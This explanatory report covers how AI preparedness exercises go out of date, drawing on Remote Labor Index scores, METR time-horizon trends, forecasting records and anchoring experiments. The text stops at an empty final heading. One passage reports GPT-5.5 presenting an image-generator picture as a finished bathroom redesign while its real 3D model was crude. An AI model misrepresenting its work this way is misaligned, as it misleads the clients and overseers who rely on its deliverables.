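# Keeping AI preparedness exercises and scenarios valid as AI capabilities change

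## Exercises, scenarios and the problem of changing AI capabilities

A preparedness exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency. Governments, health agencies and companies run exercises so that the people who would have to respond can try out their plans and find the gaps while mistakes do little harm. Some organisations now rehearse emergencies that involve artificial intelligence, and each of these exercises depends on a capability assumption, which is a stated or unstated view of what AI systems can do. Planners settle on that view when they write the material, but people may use the material months or years later, when AI systems can often do much more.

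The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test whether AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps with little human help) can do real freelance projects. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, design and data analysis. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work, which took 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best of six agents succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (about six), and the researchers described the systems of the time as "far from capable" of doing such work on their own. Thirteen months later the AI company Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude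 Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its score is 41.3%, or about 99 projects.

Suppose a labour ministry wrote an exercise in October 2025 about online freelancers suddenly losing income, and first ran it in November 2026. The briefing would give the AI agents' success rate as one project in forty. It would probably add that clients can easily spot the failures, because Mazeika and colleagues found corrupted files in 17.6% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, and saw eight-second videos where the client had asked for eight minutes. Halfway through the session, the officials learn that a large platform has lost a third of its design work in a month. Those who believe the briefing will look for another cause, or expect the clients to come back once they see the agents'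 work. Given what they have read, it is sensible to wait for more data. At a success rate of two in five, however, the same news is much more likely to mean that agents are taking the work, and the ministry needs to know how fast it can start income support and which platforms will share their figures. The officials would have practised the wrong decision and become more confident in it.

The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% does not measure model improvement alone, because the testers also improved the test conditions. By July 2026, when the best score was 15.8% according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% at the time), each agent had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 or $150 for a project, and a second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. This matters less to a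 planner than to a researcher, since people outside the laboratory can make the same improvements. The test's limited scope matters more. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

### Types of exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes a common method for all kinds of exercises. Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) divides them into those in which people talk and those in which they act.

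A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented emergency without moving any equipment. They usually sit around a table with copies of their own plans. FEMA also classes games as discussion-based exercises. In a game, players make decisions under fixed rules, often in opposing teams, and then see the consequences. Wargames are the best-known example.

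Exercises in which participants act, and do not just discuss, include drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. A drill is repeated practice of one procedure. NACCHO, the US association of county and city health officials, gives the example of a fire department practising decontamination. A functional exercise tests how several teams or agencies coordinate in real time. The staff of an emergency centre take calls, issue orders and request supplies, but the trucks and crews usually exist only on paper. In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send real people and equipment to a site, and actors may carry cards that list the symptoms they should show.

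The World Health Organization (WHO) uses almost the same four types, with "field exercise" for the largest, and recommends that countries work through all of them in order of difficulty. *PIPDeploy* (Ghiga, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) describes a WHO tabletop prompted by the influenza pandemic of 2009, when many countries that had asked for donated vaccine had no plan for distributing it, and deliveries suffered. Vaccination managers, regulators and logistics chiefs play in teams of up to five in an imaginary country called Timoa. Over one day they go through five missions, which include the legal steps for importing a vaccine, public panic and an overloaded supply chain, and they collect cards that stand for resources. Participants reported that the exercise helped them find gaps in their own national plans. Finding such gaps is the usual reason for holding a tabletop, which costs little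 and lets people admit that they do not know who is in charge.

### How planners make an exercise

Planners start by setting objectives, which FEMA says should be specific and measurable. In its model example, the staff of the fictional Central City must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of the first notification. After setting the objectives, planners write the scenario, the sequence of invented events. FEMA says it should be "plausible, realistic, and challenging", and subject-matter experts help planners get the details right.

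The planners also prepare injects, which are pieces of new information given to participants during an exercise to move the scenario on, such as a journalist's call or a second site reporting the same fault. In a tabletop, a facilitator introduces the injects, keeps the discussion on the objectives and presses for specifics. Evaluators take notes using a guide the planners wrote in advance. Straight after the exercise, participants hold a short discussion called a hot wash. The evaluators then write an after-action report on what the exercise showed and what should change. The organisers turn its findings into corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline.

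Exercises can be large, with up to five planning meetings, or quite small. *Test your scenario* (2026), a facilitator's guide from the Australian government's National AI Centre, offers hour-long AI exercises for three to five people: ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten to agree on actions. In its three scenarios, a customer-service chatbot starts to mislead customers, an AI tool for screening job applicants raises fears of discrimination, and a grant application that staff drafted with AI turns out to contain inaccurate citations. Facilitators steer the discussion away from how the AI works and towards accountability. If someone answers "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where the organisation keeps it.

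FEMA allows no major changes to an exercise's design or documents at or after the final planning meeting. The National AI Centre lets facilitators adapt the discussion but tells them to leave the core scenario alone and use the injects as written. Both rules are reasonable, because evaluators cannot judge performance against a scenario that keeps changing, and an inexperienced facilitator could easily spoil a carefully built one. But the rules also fix the scenario's assumptions about AI capabilities. The lead time between fixing those assumptions and using the material built on them can be long enough in AI to invalidate an exercise that was sound when its planners approved it.

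### Scenario fiction and training courses

People also learn what an AI emergency might look like from written scenarios, which narrate how events could unfold, and from training courses, which teach staff to recognise and respond to threats. Like exercises, both contain assumptions about what AI can do. They may well age worse than exercises, because a facilitator who follows the news can point out that a figure is old, but someone reading a document alone has no one to do this. An organisation may also give the same course to every new employee for years.

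Some descriptions of Remote Labor Index results are already out of date. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*, an undated explanatory page, says that AI agents fail at 97% of remote work and that the robots "aren't coming for your remote job tomorrow". It describes the October 2025 result accurately and warns that the gap is closing, but someone who found it in November 2026 would still come away with a success rate about one-sixteenth of the current one. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, still described current scores as in "the low single-digit percentages" after Anthropic had published 41.3%.

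### Three tests of validity

Validity is the degree to which the lessons of an exercise apply to the emergency participants may face. An exercise is valid if its scenario could happen as described, if participants practise the decisions they would need to make, and if the lessons still hold when someone uses them.

Expert review is the usual check on whether a scenario could happen, but AI changes so fast that a review soon goes out of date. An expert who read the labour ministry's draft in October 2025 might well have cut the inject about the platform as far-fetched, but would probably have kept it a year later. Reviewers who judge plausibility by what AI can do now will tend to remove the events that participants most need to rehearse.

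An exercise can have participants practise the right decisions even when its scenario is invented. Timoa does not exist, but a regulator who works out which import licence a pandemic vaccine needs in an exercise set there has learned something that applies at home. The National AI Centre's question about who owns a policy would be worth asking whichever model the chatbot used. A believable scenario can also lead participants to practise the wrong decisions, as in the ministry's exercise, where officials practised waiting when they needed to practise acting.

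Whether an exercise's lessons last is the hardest thing to check, because the exercise is over by then. Corrective actions take time, and in FEMA's model case an organisation has 90 days just to finish planning one seminar. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, so an agency that set its priorities in July 2026 could still have been carrying them out in November, based on a score less than half the best one by then.

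Memory adds a further delay through anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a value they saw earlier, even when it is uninformative or out of date. An official who learned the figure of 2.5% in an exercise may keep making low estimates of what AI can do, even after hearing a newer number.

### Three faults in a capability assumption

The ministry's assumption was too low. This error is to be expected when planners describe present systems accurately and AI then improves. It grows with time, so each reuse of the material misleads people a little more. Participants learn that they have longer to act than they do, and that they will recognise AI work by its flaws. The Center for AI Safety found a case that would have fooled an official trained to look for ugly pictures. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture of the finished room, but it had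 made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

An exercise can also assume too much AI capability. A planner who read 41.3% as the share of freelancers about to lose their livelihoods would be making the error that Brand and Burnham warn about. Measurement shortcuts can also lead to overestimates. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while humans had accepted 6.25%. A given person may also be unable to use all of a model's capabilities. Anthropic routes many of Fable 5.2's biology and cybersecurity queries to weaker models, so an exercise about misuse by an ordinary customer should not assume access to the full model. If an exercise sets the level too high, participants may rehearse unnecessarily drastic measures or stop taking the subject seriously.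 AI may later reach the assumed level, but that doesn't help people who have already done the exercise.

The remaining fault is planning for the wrong kind of threat, which a more accurate number does not fix. If the ministry updated its briefing to 41.3% but still assumed that agents would take the short, cheap jobs first, it would plan support for people who do small tasks and treat those with long projects as safe for now. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as the time a professional needed went up, and if anything it rose slightly. Agents could not do some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music, yet they finished some work worth hours of human effort in minutes. The ministry would therefore help the wrong people. Similarly, an organisation that has only rehearsed a chatbot giving bad answers has had little practice for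 an agent that takes harmful actions by itself.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study covers the whole path from a planner's assumption to a decision in a real emergency. Forecasting records, which compare dated predictions about AI with what happened, can show how quickly assumptions expire and in which direction they tend to err, but not how an expired assumption affects the people who learned it. Laboratory experiments are better for studying that effect, because researchers can give an old number or a vivid story to one group but not another and compare the two groups' judgements. However, the tasks in these experiments are artificial and the stakes are low.

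Pandemics come closest to a full test, because governments exercised for them and then faced them. Reviewers can compare the rehearsed disease with the real one, though only in hindsight and from few cases. Cyber exercises have long dealt with a changing threat, and their programme records can show how organisers keep material current, but this doesn't establish whether the updates improved anyone's response. Reports from AI wargames and tabletop exercises are the most similar in subject. They can show which capabilities organisers assumed and how players reacted, but only as far as the organisers recorded this. Published AI scenarios also draw reactions from readers, which give some indication of whether people remember an author's caveats or only the dates and the plot. Field trials of training materials follow employees at their ordinary work, sometimes for months, so they can measure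 directly how much of a lesson employees retain and whether it still offers protection.

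## Forecasting records: how quickly assumptions about AI go out of date

To judge how long an exercise will stay valid, planners need an estimate of how fast AI systems improve. Most benchmarks measure this poorly because their scores level off once models solve nearly every problem. Many forecasters therefore rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It expresses ability as a length of time, which has no upper limit.

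### How METR measures time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure it. Researchers assemble self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and use the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If they have no reliable human time for a task, they estimate one. An AI agent then attempts every task six times.

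The researchers fit a logistic curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The fitted chance is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the task length, *h* is the 50% horizon (the length at which the fitted chance is one half), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*b*), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

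METR bases a two-hour horizon on what a new hire or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours, not an experienced employee. The agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would. Its success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This variation matters for an exercise about misuse, because an attacker can pick the tasks that the agent does reliably.

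### METR's doubling times

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. The estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165.3 to 130.8 days, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The estimate for the period since 2024 was 88.6 days.

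Much of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. A planner who copied GPT-5's horizon into a briefing in December 2025 would have had an outdated number a month later, even if no new AI system had appeared.

METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presents results on tasks that matter for AI research. Its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were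 still growing exponentially. The summary gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, close to METR's January figure for the period since 2023. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

The measure is weakest at the top of its range, where planners need it most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks also cover a narrow part of working life, and METR expects horizons across all economically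 valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in the human completion times, including the error from leaving out failed attempts, as METR does. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, an assignment pattern that might change the doubling time as well.

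### Cyber capabilities

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, assuming 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, significantly outperformed the faster trend. AISI calls its fitted curve an imperfect model and does not offer it as a prediction.

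The best official estimate of the doubling time available to a planner writing a cyber exercise in November 2025 was nearly twice as long as the one published three months later. So planners who update only the level of AI capability in their material can still get the rate of improvement wrong.

Another estimate comes from the firm Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the estimate for the same model was about 12 hours. An exercise that applied either figure to both domains would therefore be wrong by a factor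 of about four in one of them.

AI time horizons vary widely even within software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times those on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four.

### The drift formula

A doubling time turns a lead time into an estimate of how far a capability assumption will have fallen behind. Let *L* be the lead time and *d* the doubling time, in the same unit. During the lead time the measured level doubles *L*/*d* times, and each doubling multiplies it by two, so:

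level when the material is used = level when planners wrote it × 2^(*L*/*d*)

If the doubling time is seven months, a 12-month lead time allows 12/7 = 1.71 doublings, which is growth by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3. The table applies the formula to the published doubling times.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 (METR) | 7 months | 1.8× | 3.3× | 5.9× |
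| Software, since 2023 (METR) | 130.8 days | 2.6× | 6.9× | 18× |
| Software, since 2024 (METR) | 88.6 days | 4.2× | 17× | 72× |
| Cyber, November 2025 estimate (AISI) | 8 months | 1.7× | 2.8× | 4.8× |
| Cyber, February 2026 estimate (AISI) | 4.7 months | 2.4× | 5.9× | 14× |
| Cyber, since 2024 (Lyptus, in The Decoder) | 5.7 months | 2.1× | 4.3× | 8.9× |

Suppose planners finished an exercise in January 2026 for use in January 2027, and took Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours as the best available. The seven-month doubling time implies a frontier horizon of about 17 hours on the day of the exercise, or roughly two working days. The doubling time for the period since 2023 implies about 37 hours, and the one since 2024 implies about 93, more than two working weeks. A scenario in which an agent works through a company's network alone would look quite different at each of these horizons.

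The choice of doubling time matters much less when the lead time is short. The slowest and fastest software rows differ by a factor of 2.3 after six months and by a factor of 12 after 18 months. Organisers cannot remove the uncertainty about the trend, but they can often shorten the time between writing an exercise and running it. The starting level is also uncertain. The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.5 differ by a factor of 4.3, which is about nine months of growth at a doubling time of 130.8 days.

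The formula assumes that the doubling time will hold, which is doubtful because growth could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the growth rate at about tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. AISI, by contrast, saw growth speed up.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a horizon 6.9 times longer does not make a system 6.9 times as useful or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found unequal units in METR's data for 26 models. After refitting the data with a more flexible curve, he reported that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though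 both are tenfold increases. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for the models.

Scores with a maximum need different treatment. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, about four doublings, or one every 3.2 months. Only one more doubling can fit below 100%, so the formula would soon give an impossible score. Planners using a score of this kind should instead ask what would change if AI could complete nearly all such projects.

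### AI 2027 against events

The formula extends a past trend, and forecasters try to improve on it by also using judgement. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made many predictions with dates and figures that can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared its own predictions with what happened. It calculated the pace of progress relative to each prediction and found in February 2026 that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted speed.

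Results varied considerably between predictions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, as predicted, while its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall grade of 65% comes from averaging by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concerned computing power, gives 75%.

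The grading also revealed an error in the graph of time horizons that the forecasters had shared. Measured horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind it. Anyone who copied the graph into a briefing also copied the error, which was unrelated to how AI developed.

An essay on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% rested mainly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI had sped up software research by only 17% of the predicted amount. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a planner should use the grade for the part of the scenario an exercise depends on rather than the average.

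In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for their own calculations. They said their biggest error was on public attention to AI, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. They also judged that China had not merged its AI projects in the way the scenario depicted for mid-2026.

Dividing the scenario's elapsed time by the pace gives the actual elapsed time, so an event that *AI 2027* places 24 months after its start would come after 37 months at a 65% pace and after 32 months at 75%. An exercise that took its dates from the scenario would have assumed too much AI capability in 2025. By November 2026, however, the scenario's authors thought that one part of it had become too slow. They concluded from a METR report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress at a level the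 scenario did not reach until five months later. The report covers only one company, and its published version was heavily redacted, so outsiders can check little of it.

### Forecasts that ran too slow

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite error. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised her forecast above it in case recent progress was faster. On 20 February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast "much too conservative" less than two months after making it.

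Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the test was running out of tasks hard enough for the model. She was persuaded by the model's having solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. The case is useful to planners because Cotra is a strong forecaster, used the best available measure, and had adjusted her forecast in case it was too low.

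A broader record comes from the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed. In it, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Cotra came third. Most respondents were fairly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, and half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value when respondents forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
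|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
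| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents forecast most of the benchmarks well but missed by 20 points on Cybench. Epoch AI attributes the miss partly to respondents not extrapolating the existing trend, and partly to a belief that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

The survey's revenue question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the old figure gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion. The outdated baseline therefore accounts for about $5 billion of the shortfall, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the other $11 billion. A planner who updates the baseline in a briefing but keeps an old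 growth rate would still make a large error.

Biology is the largest concern for emergency planners. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, which was right as far as Epoch AI knows, but they also doubted that models could give real help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI notes that another study found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding prediction record) and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI helps. If such experts had reviewed a bioterrorism exercise featuring an amateur with a capable AI assistant, they might well have removed that character as implausible.

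Forecasters overestimated public concern and the score on one programming test, but underestimated hacking, revenue and biological risk. Planners therefore cannot correct for these errors by adding a fixed margin to every forecast. The underestimates include the areas in which governments most often rehearse emergencies, so an assumption there that experts find too bold deserves a second look before anyone removes it.

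### How often forecasters change their minds

Organisations often build a scenario around a date from a respected forecast, but such dates move. The AI Futures Project publishes its medians, the dates by which its forecasters consider an event as likely as not to have happened. Its forecasts moved later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, within three months. The update defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

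Some of the change came from new models, and some from METR's revision of its measure. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 to 4 months, and of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. A forecast and a benchmark trend are therefore not independent checks on each other if the forecast is based on the trend.

The August update changed the dates only slightly, and the forecasters wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved all their medians for a "superhuman AI researcher" into 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given a 50% chance of reaching it before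 2029. The new evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The forecasters calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Forecasters are more useful when they publicly revise their estimates after new evidence. But a planner who copied the August median into a scenario for the following spring would have been using a date the forecasters had already abandoned. The range around a median, and the reasons for it, go out of date more slowly than the median date.

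### Capability and real-world effects

Time horizons describe what AI systems can do, but an emergency also depends on what people do with them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat advanced AI as transformative but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. If they are right, a scenario writer who multiplies the damage by the drift formula's 6.9 is scaling it by progress in capabilities, when the speed of human and organisational change would matter more.

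Two analyses suggest that AI's time horizons are shorter on ordinary work at AI companies than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, his reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, so that estimate must be about 12 minutes. Redwood Research finds a much smaller gap, a factor of two or three between METR's tasks and randomly selected tasks at AI companies. The two analyses use different success rates and probably different mixes of work, and their estimates of the gap differ too much for planners to apply a standard discount.

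Revenue growth is evidence that slow organisations do not always hold AI back. The combined revenue of three leading AI companies grew about 4.8-fold in 2025 and reached almost double the median forecast of an unusually optimistic group. Customers can evidently start paying for AI quickly, but sales figures do not show whether they have reorganised their work around it.

A scenario therefore needs two assumptions where planners usually write one: what AI systems can do on the date of the exercise, and how many people and organisations are using that ability. The two need separate evidence and go out of date at different speeds. In the labour ministry's exercise, officials can use the share of freelance projects that an agent can complete to judge what might happen to incomes, but how soon it happens depends on clients, platforms and contracts. The ministry could keep the higher success rate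 and rehearse two versions, one in which incomes fall over two years and one in which they fall over two months.

The balance is different when an emergency can happen after only a few people adopt the technology. One criminal group with a capable agent can attack a hospital without waiting for the rest of society to reorganise, but the hospital needs time to change its procedures, train its staff and buy new software. In a cyber scenario, the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe therefore slows the defenders more than the attackers. Planners who use it as a reason to assume weaker attacks would make the exercise easier where the real event would be hardest.

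## Laboratory experiments: anchors, vivid scenarios and exponential growth

Planners can replace an outdated figure in a briefing, but people who attended last year's exercise still remember the old one. Psychologists have spent half a century studying how numbers and stories affect people's later judgments. Their experiments suggest that outdated assumptions about AI capabilities will keep influencing people after the documents are updated, and they suggest some ways to reduce that influence.

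### Anchoring on a number

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (*Judgment under Uncertainty*, 1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

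Researchers often measure the strength of anchoring with an index, dividing the gap between the two groups' estimates by the gap between their anchors. The index is 0% if people ignore the anchor and 100% if they adopt it. For the wheel of fortune it is 20/55, or about 36%.

The anchoring effect has held up better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) retested 13 published effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, some in laboratories and some online. To test anchoring, they gave people a number that was plainly too high or too low, then asked them to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest or the number of babies born in the US each day. The effect was larger than in the original study, while two of the other 12 effects did not appear.

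A later meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pooled 2,601 results. On average, the estimates of people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one differed by 0.825 standard deviations, a large effect that remained large after a correction for unpublished null results. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one setting. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured a different kind of quantity, or when people saw it without comparing it with anything.

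A capability figure in a briefing comes from a source that participants have reason to trust, and it usually measures the same thing that they will later have to judge. They also reason from it for an hour or more, which is closer to comparing against a number than to merely seeing one. Anchoring therefore seems likely to be fairly strong in an exercise. A number in an appendix that nobody discusses probably has much less effect.

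An anchor for one quantity may have only a limited effect on estimates of another, however. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) describes an experiment in which an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate affected estimates of its height but not its width. In another, Toronto residents considered paying either $25 or $200 to clean up some lakes. The amount changed their estimates of what the average resident would give, but not of how many residents would give $100. Officials who learned that AI agents succeed on 2.5% of freelance projects may therefore keep guessing low about success rates, without necessarily misjudging how many weeks they have to arrange income support. Misjudging the time available matters more to the ministry, and the anchoring experiments are less informative about that error.

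### Anchoring in professionals

Anchors can affect experts' judgments even in their own field. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale let estate agents and students tour a house, gave them the information that valuers normally use, and varied only the listing price. The agents' valuations differed by more than $7,000, almost 10% of the value of the house, depending on the listing price they were given.

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, found a larger effect among 170 Polish property professionals. Five experts first valued a flat at an average of 217,000 zloty from a short description. The 170 then read the same description with an added sentence proposing a price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zloty. Those given the lower price valued the flat at 195,882 zloty on average and those given the higher price at 267,508, an anchoring index of 46%.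 Neither education nor years of experience was clearly related to the accuracy of the valuations. A field experiment with estate agents, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an index of 67%.

These studies probably overstate the bias, because an asking price carries information. A valuer who knows little about a flat can sensibly assume that the seller knows something and move towards the seller's figure. Węgrzyn and Kuta (2024) ruled out that explanation in a trial with students in Krakow by using random numbers as anchors, which still shifted price estimates by up to 10.5% of the asking price. The evidence on expertise is also more mixed than the property studies suggest. An earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, listed knowledge of the subject among the factors that weaken anchoring. AI specialists may be less susceptible than the generalists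 who make up most of the participants in a government exercise, but planners have no good reason to assume that specialists are immune.

### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Later researchers have favoured a different explanation, called selective accessibility or activation. On this account, people decide whether the true value is above or below the anchor by considering whether it might equal the anchor, and they recall facts that fit. Those facts are then the easiest to remember when they make their own estimate. In an experiment that Chapman and Johnson describe, people who had just considered whether Germany's average temperature was above or below 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun", while those asked about 5°C were quicker to recognise "cold" and "snow".

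Chapman and Johnson found the same pattern in what people pay attention to. They asked 24 students what rent they would pay for an apartment shown next to a very good or a very bad one, and recorded which details the students looked at on a computer screen. Students spent longer looking at the apartment's best feature when it was shown next to a good apartment, and longer looking at its worst feature when it was shown next to a bad one.

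If this explanation is right, a briefing that gives a 2.5% success rate leads people to look for evidence that agents fail, such as corrupted files and eight-second videos, and those examples remain easy to recall after the number has changed. In another of Chapman and Johnson's experiments, anchoring was stronger when people had first thought of many features of the thing they were judging, because they had more material in which to find support for the anchor. This is a concern because good tabletop exercises require the same kind of detailed thinking.

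### Imagining an outcome

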